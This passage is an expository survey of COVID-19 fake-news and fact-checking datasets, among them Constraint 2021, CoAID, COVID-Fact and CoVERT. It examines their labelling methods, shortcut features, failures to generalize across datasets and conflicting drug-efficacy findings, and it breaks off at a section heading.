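*A Heuristic-driven Ensemble Framework for COVID-19 Fake News Detection* (Das, Basak and Dutta, 2021) examines the accounts and websites that appear in the posts. In the training data, all 274 posts linking to Sky News and all 258 linking to the medical site Medscape were real. All 253 linking to The Spoof and all 68 linking to NewsThump were fake. These last two are satirical sites, whose writers did not expect anyone to believe their untrue stories, and they supply about a tenth of the fake training posts.

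Das and colleagues turned this pattern into a rule. If more than 88% of the training posts that mention an account share a label, the program gives that label to any new post that mentions the account. If no account meets this threshold, the program applies the same test to the website the post links to, and it uses language models only if that fails too. The rule raised the system's F1 from 98.31% to 98.83%, so the program did slightly better when it ignored the text of posts that the rule could label. A link to The Guardian was almost enough to get a post labelled fake, because five of the six training posts with such links (83%) were fake.

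### Constraint 2021

The English task of the Constraint 2021 contest used this dataset and drew 166 teams. The organisers ranked them by weighted F1, which averages the F1 of each class in proportion to its size. *g2tmn at Constraint@AAAI2021* (Glazkova, Glazkov and Trifonov, 2020) describes the winning system, which scored 98.69%, equivalent to about 28 mistakes in 2,140 posts.

They used a version of BERT that had already been trained on tweets about the pandemic. BERT is a language model that represents each word in the context of the words around it. They trained three copies on the contest's posts and combined their predictions by voting. They left the names of other accounts in the text, partly because a mention of a large news channel such as CNN tended to indicate a real post. Adding training data from two other COVID-19 collections did not improve the results.

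The remaining errors often depended on the topic. The system tended to accept false reports of case numbers, which resemble official bulletins, and to reject true posts about vaccines or politics. One misclassified post states that Northern Ireland was testing for the virus at ten times Scotland's rate. A reader would have to look up both rates to check this.

### The same programs on other COVID-19 posts

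In *Model Generalization on COVID-19 Fake News Detection*, Bang, Ishii and colleagues (2021) trained language models on the contest data and tested them on Tweets-19, a small set of tweets about the same disease that other researchers had graded by how much false information they appeared to contain. The best model's weighted F1 fell from 98.13% on the contest data to 33.65% on Tweets-19. A classifier that had learned to recognise falsehoods about COVID-19 should have done fairly well on both.

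This drop put the model below two very weak baselines. The same language model with no training on the task scored 46.24% on Tweets-19, so training on the contest data made it worse at judging these tweets. Because 172 of the 200 test tweets are real, a program that always answered "real" would score about 80%.

In *Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection*, Suprem and Pu (2022) ran a broader test with nine datasets. One appears to be the contest data, because the paper they cite for it, *A Heuristic-driven Uncertainty based Ensemble Framework for Fake News Detection in Tweets* (2021), describes a contest entry. A model trained on that dataset scored an F1 of 0.96 on the dataset's own test posts. The table gives the model's scores on other datasets, alongside the score of a model trained on each dataset's own data.

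| Test collection | Model trained on the contest data | Drop from 0.96 | Model trained on this collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 Rumor (social media posts) | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| COVID-CQ (tweets on a drug treatment) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Agarwal's collection, articles | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Agarwal's collection, titles | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Patel's collection, articles | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
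| Patel's collection, titles | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| CMU-MisCov19 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| CoAID (news summaries) | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

As the last column shows, even a model trained on the collection's own data scores only about 0.55 on COVID-CQ and CMU-MisCov19, so a low score there is weak evidence of poor transfer. COVID-CQ's labels also record whether a tweet is for or against the treatment, not whether it is true. On CoAID and the collections by Agarwal and Patel, a model trained on the collection's own data scores at least 0.95, so the contest model's much lower scores do indicate poor transfer. Transfer was also poor in the other direction, with a model trained on CoAID scoring 0.51 on the contest data.

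Li and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy when the topic also changed. Their model correctly classified 95.61% of the pandemic posts, but 48.27% of older news headlines and 38.73% of older articles.

*Testing the Generalization of Neural Language Models for COVID-19 Misinformation Detection* (Wahle, Ashok and colleagues, 2022) trained 15 models separately on each of five datasets. The generalization it tests is whether a type of model suits many datasets, not whether what a model learned from one dataset carries over to another. Even with separate training, the results varied widely. The kind of model that won Constraint 2021 reached a macro-F1 of 0.94 on CoAID but only 0.40 on a collection of fact-checked news.

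### CoAID and ReCOVery: labelling a claim or its publisher

Part of the loss occurs because the datasets' labels mean different things. Tweets-19 labels tweets by how false they appear, while the contest data labels posts by who published or debunked them. CoAID and ReCOVery, two other widely used COVID-19 datasets, differ from each other in a similar way.

CoAID labels each claim or article about health "true" or "false". Abdul-Mageed and colleagues count 1,215 claims and 3,553 news items in it, along with about 160,000 related tweets. ReCOVery instead gives each article the credibility rating of its outlet, and gives tweets about the article the same label. Its creators reviewed about 2,000 news outlets, chose 60 with extremely high or low credibility, and collected 2,029 of their articles on the pandemic.

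Labelling by outlet takes little work, because 60 ratings cover all 2,029 articles, and it may be a reasonable guess about an article nobody has checked. But the label is wrong whenever a poor outlet reprints an accurate agency report or a good one makes a mistake. Labels on tweets are even less direct, since a tweet that shares an unreliable article in order to mock it is also labelled "unreliable". Choosing only outlets at the two extremes also leaves out the middling ones, where a reader would most need help.

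Datasets of tweets can also contain many duplicates, because people who share an article often post the same headline. When Abdul-Mageed and colleagues removed duplicates from ReCOVery, the number of fake tweets in its test portion fell from 2,284 to 139. A program tested on the full set could have recognised many of the tweets from its training data. After the removal, their best F1 score for fake tweets was 68% on ReCOVery and 90% on CoAID.

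High scores are easier to get on CoAID because its most frequent words predict its labels unrealistically well. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) tested 36 datasets of claims by training a simple classifier on only the 40 most frequent words in each. It found this problem in six of them, including CoAID. CoAID also failed a test of whether claims contain enough information to check. For example, nobody can verify "The senator said the earth is flat" without knowing which senator. By this standard, more than a quarter of CoAID's examples may be impossible to assess even with a web search.

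The same researchers tested an early-2024 version of GPT-4 on CoAID's claims without training it on the dataset. It scored an F1 of 60.3% without web search and 62.0% with it, while the best model that Wahle and colleagues trained on CoAID's news articles reached 96%. The two tests used different parts of the dataset, and the language models of 2026 are far stronger, but the gap is what we would expect if trained models benefit from patterns in the dataset that other models have not seen. GPT-4's score is also a lower bound. On another dataset, LIAR-New, reviewers found valid reasoning in 55 of 100 answers that the labels marked wrong.

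### Labels that age

Official advice on COVID-19 changed while researchers were collecting these posts. Until early April 2020, the CDC told healthy people they did not need to wear masks. On 3 April it began recommending cloth face coverings in public, and on 5 June the WHO advised governments to encourage masks where the virus was spreading widely and people could not keep their distance. *Constraint 2021* (2021), a paper by one team in the contest, illustrates the "real" class with the post "Wearing mask can protect you from the virus". In February 2020, that post would have gone against the CDC's advice.

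Guidance on how the virus spreads changed more slowly. On 28 March 2020 the WHO tweeted, under the word "FACT", that COVID-19 was not airborne. By the end of April 2021, its public guidance said that people could also catch the virus from aerosols, fine particles that stay in the air or travel farther than a metre. The tweet came from one of the 14 trusted sources and contained useful information, so it met both the dataset's conditions for "real".

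These two cases involve different kinds of statement. "The CDC does not recommend masks for healthy people" was true in March 2020 and false a month later, because the CDC changed its advice. "Masks do not protect the public" is a claim about masks themselves, so no announcement could change whether it is true. For a claim like this, a fixed label records only that some authority accepted or rejected it at the time. A program that matched every label in the dataset would reproduce the official view of 2020, including its mistakes.

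Other statements can become false or true over time because they omit their date. One post labelled real states that the CDC "currently" reports 99,031 deaths, which was correct for a short time in 2020. Abdul-Mageed and colleagues list "Royal Palace confirms Queen Elizabeth tests positive for coronavirus" among the posts that a classifier labelled fake. That was a hoax in 2020, but in February 2022 Buckingham Palace announced that the Queen had tested positive.

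A date on every post would solve much of this, because a checker could then judge the post against what was true, or what the evidence supported, on that day. The version of the dataset that Glazkova and colleagues describe has only an identifier, the text and the label for each post. Thibault and colleagues found that few misinformation datasets include dates and urged makers of new ones to add them.

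### A first filter for human reviewers

Supporters of these classifiers don't usually propose letting a program make the final decision. Bang and colleagues argue that fact-checkers cannot keep up with the volume of posts and need automatic help. A classifier could screen every post and pass the suspicious ones to people, who would look for evidence. It would have to catch most of the false posts while flagging few enough for people to read, but it wouldn't have to identify why a claim is false.

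Nearly half the contest posts are fake, a far higher share than in most streams of posts, so the contest scores make the task look easier than it usually is. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 98% of fake posts and 98% of real ones. If a share p of all posts is fake, the share of the posts it flags that are actually fake is 0.98p / (0.98p + 0.02(1 − p)). This is 98% when p is 48%, as in the contest, but only half when p is 2%. Reviewers might well accept that, since they would read about 4% of all posts and find nearly every fake.

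The results on Tweets-19 are much worse. Bang and colleagues' model caught 99% of the fake tweets, but only 17% of the tweets it flagged were fake. On a test set of 200 tweets with 28 fakes, that means it flagged about 165 tweets, 137 of them wrongly, and left only about 35 that reviewers could skip. It probably flagged so many true tweets because ordinary people wrote most of them, and it had learned to associate truth with the style of official accounts.

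Two studies found ways to make such a filter work better on other collections. Bang and colleagues used labelled tweets from Tweets-19 to pick the 64 contest posts that helped most, and trained on those alone. Weighted F1 on Tweets-19 rose from 33.65% to 54.33%, though on the contest data it fell to 87.69%. Suprem and Pu let the model abstain when a post lies far from anything in the training data, or when the most similar training posts have a different label from the one it predicts, which would leave those posts for people to handle. For a model trained on COVID-19 Rumor, abstaining raised F1 on CoAID from 0.40 to 0.76.

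Li and colleagues instead kept only the cases in which two programs agreed. One used the text and the other used only the five numbers. They agreed on 6,705 of 8,560 posts and were correct on about 97% of those, which would leave 1,855 posts for people to check. But both programs were trained on the same dataset, so on unfamiliar posts they could agree and both be wrong.

People who spread false claims can also get around a filter that relies on style. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite true and false posts from 16 datasets in a formal or informal tone while keeping their meaning. They paired tone with the label in the training data and reversed the pairing in the test data. The average accuracy of one trained classifier, DeBERTa, fell from 80.2% to 6.7%, while that of Llama 3, a general language model not trained on the datasets, fell only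 from 58.8% to 56.4%. The experiment shows that a trained classifier can come to depend almost completely on tone when tone predicts the labels. However, the reversal is more extreme than what a filter would normally face, and neither this study nor the quality ratings by Thibault and colleagues covers the COVID-19 Fake News Dataset.

The transfer results therefore support a narrow version of the defence. A claim-only filter can save work on posts that closely resemble its training data, if people keep checking samples of what it lets through and retrain it as topics and language change. Even then, the reviewer has to start the fact-check from scratch, because the filter flags posts without giving evidence, unlike datasets such as COVID-Fact, which attach sources to each claim.

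## COVID-Fact: claims about the pandemic checked against cited evidence

A program meant to save reviewers the search for evidence has to do the search itself. Most datasets that test this ability, including COVID-Fact, follow a format that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues introduced in *FEVER* (Fact Extraction and VERification, 2018).

### The FEVER format

In NLI, the premise comes with the hypothesis. In FEVER, the program receives only a claim and has to do three things:

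1. Search a large collection, in this case the opening sections of Wikipedia articles, for documents that bear on the claim.
2. Pick out the sentences that serve as evidence.
3. Answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

The first two answers count as correct only if the program also returns the right evidence. For instance, the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA needs sentences from two articles, one on the riots and one on Los Angeles County.

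Annotators wrote the 185,445 claims from Wikipedia sentences and altered many of them, for example by negating them or swapping one name for another. Other annotators then labelled the claims using Wikipedia alone. Their guidelines set a strict standard for refutation. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships. The right label is "not enough information".

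Thorne and colleagues' own program got 31.87% of the test claims right, or 50.91% if the evidence did not have to be correct. The same kind of model got 80.8% right on a similar set when it was given the gold evidence (the sentences annotators had attached to each claim), so finding the evidence was harder than judging it. The gold evidence is also incomplete. Annotators found about 72% of the sentences that experts with no time limit found, so a program could return a good sentence and still be marked wrong. For a later contest, *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), the organisers had people judge any new evidence that the entrants' programs found, and added it to the test set.

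Thorne and colleagues deliberately avoided the labels "true" and "false", since they did not consider Wikipedia the only source worth consulting.

### True claims from Reddit

*COVID-Fact* (Saakyan, Chakrabarty and Muresan, 2021) applies this format to 4,086 claims about the pandemic, using only the labels "supported" and "refuted". Its true claims are titles of posts on r/COVID19, a strictly moderated Reddit forum where every post must link to a source such as a research paper, a preprint or a government report.

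| Step | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Collect posts | 22,646 |
| Drop questions and titles without a main verb | 6,154 |
| Drop posts that fail the filters for trustworthiness | 1,526 |
| Have three volunteers confirm that each title is a proper claim | 1,407 |
| Drop claims for which crowd workers could not agree on evidence | 1,296 |

The trustworthiness filters removed a post if moderators had taken it down, if fewer than 70% of votes were in its favour, if the linked site was not among the 50,000 or so most visited, or if the linked page was missing from Google's first five results for the title. None of these filters checks the claim itself. Like the tweets labelled "real" in the COVID-19 Fake News Dataset, claims are selected by indirect signs such as their source, but here a person must also find a sentence that supports each claim.

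To find those sentences, the researchers added four more pages from Google's results to each linked source. A program selected the five sentences closest in meaning to the claim, and crowd workers with no medical training marked the ones that supported it. The options also included a trap sentence, which was the claim with "It is not true that" in front, and the researchers rejected the work of anyone who chose it. When a second group of workers repeated the task for 100 claims, the two groups' majority verdicts had a kappa of 0.5, which is moderate agreement.

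### False claims by machine

FEVER's annotators wrote their false claims by hand, which is slow and expensive. Saakyan and colleagues automated this step:

1. A language model trained on scientific claims picks out the words that matter most to its verdict. In "Oxford vaccine triggers immune response", an important word is "triggers".
2. A second model, trained on papers about COVID-19, fills the gap with 10 to 30 alternatives, such as "inhibits".
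3. An NLI model scores how strongly each new sentence contradicts the original. The researchers kept up to three sentences that scored above 0.9 out of 1.

The evidence for the true claim is then also evidence against the false one. This procedure produced all 2,790 refuted claims.

Many of the swaps reverse the meaning, as when closed environments "prevent" transmission instead of "facilitating" it, but others do not. The paper gives "WHO takes key action" as a counter-claim to "FDA takes key action", and it counts a change from "rare" to "systemic" allergic reactions as a reversal. Both pairs are neutral in NLI terms, because both agencies can act and a reaction can be both rare and systemic.

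The human check on this step was too weak to catch the problem, because crowd workers were asked whether the original claim implied the new one. An unrelated claim isn't implied either, so it would have passed as a contradiction. The workers judged five candidates for each of 150 original claims, and at the 0.9 cut-off their majority view matched the program's for 76% of the candidates it accepted.

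Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2021), in *MultiVerS*, inspected counter-claims by hand and judged only about a third to be truly refuted, though they do not report how many they inspected. Most of the others were ungrammatical or unrelated to the evidence. In one, the program changed the antibody treatment "Regn-cov2" to "On-cov2", which does not exist. In another, it changed "immunity is maintained at 6 months" to "6 weeks", which follows from the original claim. If the same share held across all the counter-claims, about 1,860 of COVID-Fact's 4,086 labels would be wrong.

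### Scores in 2021 and 2026

Saakyan and colleagues' program searched Google and kept the five sentences most similar to the claim. It retrieved gold evidence for 52% of the claims, but only 22% of the sentences it returned were gold, which gives an F1 of about 31%.

RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, was trained on the dataset to give the verdict. It was right 83.5% of the time with gold evidence, the sentences annotators had chosen, and 84.7% with the five retrieved sentences. The score fell to 43.3% when at least one retrieved sentence also had to be gold, so about half of the correct verdicts came without any gold evidence. Other sentences may have worked just as well, or the model may have learned to recognise altered claims by other means.

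A version of the model given only the claims, without the evidence, had an accuracy of 67.5% and a macro-F1 of 40%. Always answering "refuted" would give an accuracy of 67.8% and the same macro-F1, because 274 of the 404 test claims are refuted, so the claim-only model probably learned nothing. The researchers took its score as a sign that the wording does not give the label away, which would be an advantage over the COVID-19 Fake News Dataset, where word frequencies alone reach 93%. But a better-trained claim-only model might still find cues in the wording.

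A model trained on COVID-Fact also performed well on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims whose false versions were written by hand. It classified 80.8% of SciFact's supported and refuted claims correctly, close to the 83.7% of a model trained on SciFact itself. Models can therefore learn something about comparing claims with research from COVID-Fact, despite its faulty labels.

In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 COVID-Fact's claims, along with passages retrieved from a medical library of 30.3 million passages. The model could answer "supported", "refuted", "no evidence", or "ambiguous" if the passages conflicted. Its score depends heavily on which answers count as calling a claim false. The last row, added for comparison, is for a program that rejects every claim.

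| Answers counted as "false" | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 94.8% | 33.7% | 49.7% |
| Refuted, no evidence | 82.9% | 67.8% | 74.6% |
| Refuted, no evidence, ambiguous | 80.3% | 76.3% | 78.2% |
| Every claim | 68.4% | 100% | 81.2% |

GPT-5.4 found a direct refutation for only a third of the claims labelled "refuted". Huang and colleagues blame the library, which does not hold the news and other web pages that much of COVID-Fact's evidence comes from. But many of the labels may also be wrong. The figure is close to Wadden and colleagues' estimate of how many counter-claims are really refuted, and a careful model should not refute a claim about "On-cov2". Neither study separates these two explanations, so a low score on COVID-Fact is weak evidence of how well a strong model checks facts.

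### What machine-made falsehoods leave out

Even a perfect set of counter-claims would differ from real misinformation. Each counter-claim starts as a true sentence with a source, so evidence against it always exists, usually in a sentence with nearly the same words. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) examined how journalists at PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 real claims. They found evidence that directly conflicted with the claim in only 20 cases.

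In 49 cases, the journalists needed to know where the claim had come from, which a program can't work out from the claim's text alone. One post warned that half a million sharks could be killed to make COVID-19 vaccines. No document directly contradicted this, because nobody had a reason to write one. Fact-checkers traced the claim to the assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, an oil harvested from sharks, and showed that that assumption was wrong. Other claims misread a real law or repeated a satirical article as news.

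The 75 claims are a small sample from two American sites that choose what to investigate. Still, they suggest a limitation that better word-swapping would not fix. False stories often spread because reliable information is scarce, but COVID-Fact has no label for claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes.

### CoVERT: real tweets and human searches

*CoVERT* (Mohr, Wührl and Klinger, 2022) uses claims from Twitter rather than invented ones. The team collected tweets from January 2020 to June 2021 that mentioned COVID-19, a word such as "vaccine" or "symptom", and some form of "cause". They used programs to filter these for medical claims, then drew 300 at random.

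Three crowd workers with a background in biomedicine or a related subject checked each tweet. They searched Google for its key terms, preferring government sites, news and scientific articles, and reported whether a source confirmed the claim, a source refuted it, or they could find neither. Workers who found a source supplied a link and the relevant passage, and those who found none within two minutes stopped searching. The majority verdict became the label, and the two tweets on which all three workers gave different answers were labelled "not enough information".

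| | FEVER | COVID-Fact | CoVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the false claims | Annotators | A language model | Twitter users |
| Who found the evidence | Annotators, in Wikipedia | Programs, then crowd workers | Crowd workers, on the web |
| Supported | 93,367 | 1,296 | 198 |
| Refuted | 43,107 | 2,790 | 66 |
| Not enough information | 48,971 | No such label | 36 |
| Agreement (kappa) | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.44 |

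The kappas are only roughly comparable because they measure agreement on different tasks, but CoVERT's low figure is to be expected when workers choose their own sources. Two or more workers linked to the same page for only 78 of the 300 tweets. In five cases, two workers cited the same page but disagreed about what it showed, including one on whether COVID-19 can cause hearing problems and dizziness.

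Tweets also mix claims of different kinds. One says that COVID-19 causes heart inflammation "in like 70% of people", and the attached evidence explains how the virus can damage the heart but gives no percentage. A strict checker would call this evidence insufficient, while a lenient one would accept it.

Mohr and colleagues then tested whether the evidence helped a model check the tweets. A model trained on FEVER reached an F1 of 0.60 with "evidence" that BERT generated by filling in a blanked-out word of the tweet. Its score fell to 0.46 with the passages that workers had found, partly because these were much longer than anything in FEVER. After further training on such passages, it reached 0.69. The test set was small, and the retrained model rarely predicted "not enough information", since tweets with that label come with no passages to learn from.

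### Adding evidence to the COVID-19 Fake News Dataset

Researchers can also collect evidence for claims that are already labelled. Rawat and Kanojia (2021) did this for the COVID-19 Fake News Dataset in *Automated Evidence Collection for Fake News Detection*. Their program searched Google for each post, kept up to three pages that closely resembled it, and extracted the most similar sentences. A language model summarised these, and a classifier received the summary along with the post.

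The scores rose for every classifier they tried. With the better of two summarisers, an SVM's F1 rose from 96.39% to 97.61%, and that of XLNet, the best model, from 98.92% to 99.25%. On 2,140 test posts, XLNet's gain is about seven fewer mistakes. Rawat and Kanojia call the dataset saturated, meaning that scores on it have almost no room to improve.

It is also unclear what information the classifiers used from the summaries. The method does not check whether a page supports or refutes the post, and a page that repeats a hoax resembles it at least as closely as one that debunks it. The paper's sample evidence includes the sentence "PolitiFact found no evidence that anyone has died from complications" of a trial vaccination. PolitiFact is one of the sites whose verdicts supplied the dataset's "fake" labels. The program skipped a list of blocked addresses, but the fact-checker's conclusion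 still reached the classifier.

Glockner and colleagues call this leaked evidence, because it did not exist until someone had checked the claim. In MultiFC, a large dataset with evidence from Google, they found it for 69.7% of the false or misleading claims. A model they trained on the PolitiFact part of the dataset had an F1 of 59.3% on claims with leaked evidence and 25.9% on the rest. Rawat and Kanojia did not measure leakage, so some of their small gain may come from looking up the answer, which helps when an old rumour resurfaces but not with a new one.

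### A myth translated into logic

All these systems learn from examples what counts as a conflict. Groza (2020), in *Detecting fake news for the new coronavirus*, used formal logic instead. His method relies on an ontology, a list of concepts and the relations between them, written so that a program called a reasoner can draw conclusions from it. One example pairs the myth "Covid-19 can affect elderly only" with the fact "Covid-19 can affect anyone". In his notation, where ⊑ means "is included in" and ∀ means "only", they become:

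- Myth: Covid-19 ⊑ ∀affects.Elderly (COVID-19 affects only elderly people)
- Fact: Covid-19 ⊑ ∀affects.Person (COVID-19 affects only people)

These two lines do not conflict. Elderly people are people, so both would hold if the virus infected nobody under 65. The translation of the fact has lost the word "anyone". To get a contradiction, Groza adds a patient and a definition:

1. COVID-19 affects Jon, who is 40.
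2. Elderly people are over 65.
3. According to the myth, anyone whom COVID-19 affects is elderly, so Jon is elderly.
4. Jon is therefore over 65, which contradicts his age of 40.

The official fact plays no part in this derivation. One infected 40-year-old and a definition are enough.

Groza also tried an automatic version. A tool called FRED translated both sentences, and merging the results produced a single "affect" event with two sufferers, an elderly person and a person. Groza then added by hand the knowledge that made the sentences contradict each other: the second person is not elderly, and if an event has the quality "only" and one of its sufferers is elderly, every other sufferer must be elderly too. The reasoner then found that the second person both was and was not elderly.

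The translation was also unreliable. FRED at first linked the vitamin in "You should take vitamin C" to a singer called Vitamin C, and in another myth it treated hand dryers and the coronavirus as the same thing. Groza presents the work as preliminary and reports no accuracy figures.

### Contradiction with a trusted set

Groza's example is a small version of what the larger systems do. In FEVER's terms, a claim is supported if the statements a checker trusts entail it, refuted if it cannot be true alongside them, and otherwise labelled "not enough information".

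FEVER's annotators accepted strong reasons instead of strict proof, but the structure is the same. T is Wikipedia in FEVER, the linked sources in COVID-Fact, and whatever a worker found credible in CoVERT. Once T is fixed, fact-checking becomes a search for contradictions, which is often difficult.

However, the reasoner establishes only that the myth, Jon's record and the definition of "elderly" cannot all be right. Someone who trusted the myth could conclude from the same contradiction that Jon's test result was wrong. The myth is rejected because Groza marked it as untrusted before the reasoner started, and that decision supplies the outside knowledge about COVID-19. If a pharmacist had put Ardolan's misprinted leaflet in T, the same procedure would have refuted the correct dose.

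Relying on trusted sources also requires interpreting their statements. Groza lists the myth that rinsing the nose with saline helps prevent infection next to the official reply that there is no evidence it does. Both can be true, so a reasoner finds no conflict unless somebody adds the rule that a remedy without evidence does not work. Trusted statements can also become outdated, as the WHO's tweet about airborne spread did.

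A trusted set may even contain contradictions. Thorne and colleagues' program found two Wikipedia pages that disagreed about the size of Pakistan's economy, one ranking it 41st in the world and the other 42nd. In classical logic, inconsistent premises entail every statement, so a system that accepted both pages as true could support and refute any claim. Practical systems avoid this by using only a few passages at a time, so their verdicts can depend on which page they retrieve.

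## COVID-19 drug studies: findings that contradict one another

Researchers can also look for conflicts by comparing published findings with each other, without first choosing which to trust. Nobody has to label each finding true or false, as people did with posts in the COVID-19 Fake News Dataset. Early in the pandemic, doctors had to rely on small clinical reports and unreviewed preprints, and many of these disagreed about which existing drugs helped.

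### Cardiovascular abstracts

An earlier collection of this kind, *A corpus of potentially contradictory research claims from cardiovascular research abstracts* (Alamri and Stevenson, 2016), covers heart disease. It starts from systematic reviews, which gather the studies on one question and often combine their results statistically. These reviews usually include a forest plot, a diagram that shows whether each study's result favours the treatment.

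1. The researchers kept 40 reviews whose forest plots suggested that the studies disagreed.
2. An annotator with a medical degree turned each review into a yes/no question, such as whether omega-3 from fatty fish lowers elderly people's risk of heart failure.
3. Two other medically trained annotators picked the sentence in each study's abstract that best answered the question, and recorded its answer as yes or no. They agreed on the answer 97% of the time.

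Two claims are potentially contradictory if they give different answers to the same question. The final corpus has 259 abstracts from 24 reviews, with 180 yes answers and 79 no answers. In each of the other 16 reviews, all the abstracts gave the same answer even though the forest plot showed differences between the studies, so studies can have different numerical results but the same stated conclusion.

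Two findings can conflict on one point and agree on another. One abstract reports that eating fish plays no major role in preventing heart failure, while another reports a lower risk among older adults who eat tuna or other baked or broiled fish, but not fried fish. The findings conflict on tuna but not on fried fish. Alamri and Stevenson judged sentences without the surrounding context to keep the task manageable. If the first study had covered only teenagers who ate fried fish, the findings would not conflict, but the labels would stay the same.

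### Pairs of claims about seven drugs

In *Detecting Contradictory COVID-19 Drug Efficacy Claims from Biomedical Literature*, Sosa, Suresh and colleagues (2022) built an NLI dataset from a collection of coronavirus papers as it stood on 17 June 2020.

1. A program extracted research claims from the full text of the papers, and people removed sentences that were not claims.
2. The team chose seven treatments, including hydroxychloroquine, remdesivir and vitamin D, and three topics: mortality, effective treatment and toxicity. For each treatment and topic, a program picked the seven most relevant claims with positive wording and the seven most relevant with negative wording.
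3. The team paired these claims with each other and drew 1,000 pairs at random.
4. Clinically trained annotators labelled the pairs, using grades of entailment and contradiction that the team later merged into the usual three labels.

Four annotators reached a kappa of 0.83 on 64 practice pairs, but each pair in the dataset had only one annotator. The team then kept 778 pairs, chosen so that no claim appeared in both the training and test data.

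These labels are looser than those of ordinary NLI and mainly record whether two papers lean the same way. Two claims count as contradictory if they concern the same drug, lean in opposite directions and have at least similar contexts. Two expressions of uncertainty count as entailment, although one does not follow from the other.

The best model was PubMedBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical papers. Sosa and colleagues trained it on four datasets in turn, from general to specific: MultiNLI, MedNLI (which uses doctors' notes), the cardiovascular corpus and their own pairs.

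| Training order | Macro-F1 | Contradictions caught |
|---|---|---|
| General to specific | 0.690 | 57.1% |
| Specific to general | 0.428 | 38.1% |
| Shuffled (average of four orders) | 0.523 | 41.6% |
| General to specific, with one claim of each pair hidden | 0.485 | 19.0% |

The team attributes the best order's advantage to its gradual move towards the target subject. But that order was also the only one tested that ended with the COVID-19 pairs, so the advantage may come from training on them last. The test set also seems to have been small. In the paper's tables of test results, every single-model recall figure is a multiple of 1/21, which suggests the set held perhaps 21 or 42 contradictions. The last row of the table shows that the wording of one claim partly predicts the label, though much less for contradictions than for the other labels.

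### Conflicts over remdesivir and hydroxychloroquine

Sosa and colleagues tested whether the model could help an expert by using it to review what researchers knew in June 2020. They ran it on 5,336 pairs of claims from 50 papers, and it marked 322 pairs as contradictions. They read the most probable contradictions but did not report how many of the 322 were genuine.

One claim came from a trial of 233 people, in which remdesivir "did not result in significant reductions" in viral RNA in patients' airways. The model labelled claims from 19 papers as contradicting this one. One was a preliminary result from a trial of 1,064 patients, which suggested that a ten-day course was "superior to placebo" for people in hospital. Both findings can be correct, because a drug can help patients recover without measurably lowering the amount of virus in their samples. Others of the 19 papers reported that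 remdesivir bound well to a viral enzyme in a computer model, or that it protected the lungs of infected monkeys.

The conflict over hydroxychloroquine involved even more dissimilar studies:

| Study | People | Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint looking back at hospital records | Critically ill patients | Death | Fewer deaths among those who took the drug |
| Randomised trial | Patients with persistent mild to moderate illness | Clearing the virus | No support for adding the drug |
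| Prevention trial | Younger, healthier people | Catching the disease | No benefit shown |

The claims in any two rows could both be true. The preprint also has a weakness that its claim does not mention. In such a study, doctors have already decided who gets the drug, so the treated patients may have had better chances from the start. A randomised trial avoids this by assigning treatment by chance. The experts had to supply this knowledge themselves because the model compared only the sentences.

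Sosa and colleagues write that their conclusions about both drugs were well supported by 2022. They chose which contradictions to discuss after they knew how the research had turned out, so the exercise is weak evidence that a reader in June 2020 would have reached the same conclusions.

### Why both findings can be correct

*BioDivergence* (Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve kinds of difference that can explain an apparent contradiction, including the patients, the place, the period, the treatment, the laboratory method and the outcome. In its example, a laboratory cut-off for the antibiotic colistin correctly identifies treatable bacteria in Greek intensive-care units but misclassifies 30% of resistant samples in Thailand. The strains and tests differed, so both reports could be accurate. A drug may likewise work only at a higher dose, or help less once other care has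 improved.

Alamri and Stevenson describe a dispute over aspirin that went on longer partly because studies measured different outcomes. One study found that aspirin prevented heart attacks, while another found little difference in death rates between people who took it often, seldom or never. After 20 years, researchers concluded that aspirin lowers the risk of non-fatal heart attacks.

Chance can also produce conflicting results in identical trials. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate from 20% to 15%, and a trial gives it to n patients and a placebo to another n. The measured difference between the two groups has a standard error, its typical variation from one trial to the next, of

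√(0.20 × 0.80/n + 0.15 × 0.85/n).

With 100 patients per group, the standard error is 5.4 percentage points, more than the drug's true effect of 5 points. About 15% of such trials would find a statistically significant benefit, meaning one too large to attribute easily to chance. In about as many, more deaths would occur among the patients who took the drug. With 1,000 patients per group, the standard error falls to 1.7 points, and about 84% of trials would find a significant benefit. "We found no significant reduction in deaths" is therefore an accurate report of most small trials of this effective drug. It contradicts "the drug reduces deaths" only if a reader takes it to mean that the drug has no effect.

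Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, give a rough idea of how often study conditions explain a conflict. They took pairs such as a drug and a disease for which a database recorded both positive and negative findings, and had a language model classify the abstracts behind each pair. Of 88,617 cases:

- 37% had compatible findings.
- 51% had an apparent conflict that differences between the studies explained.
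- 10% had a conflict that the abstracts left unexplained.
- 3% had too little evidence on the question.

The shares depend on the model's judgement and on how the database was searched, so they do not apply to medical research in general. Still, a program that reported every pair of opposite findings as a contradiction would have been wrong in most of these cases. Searches of encyclopedia text produce similar false alarms.

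Identifying why two findings differ is hard for programs. Hossain and colleagues trained a model that identified the main reason in 56.1% of cases, compared with 55.2% for always giving the most common reason. A language model produced most of the labels, so some of the apparent errors may be due to wrong labels.

### From a conflict to a review

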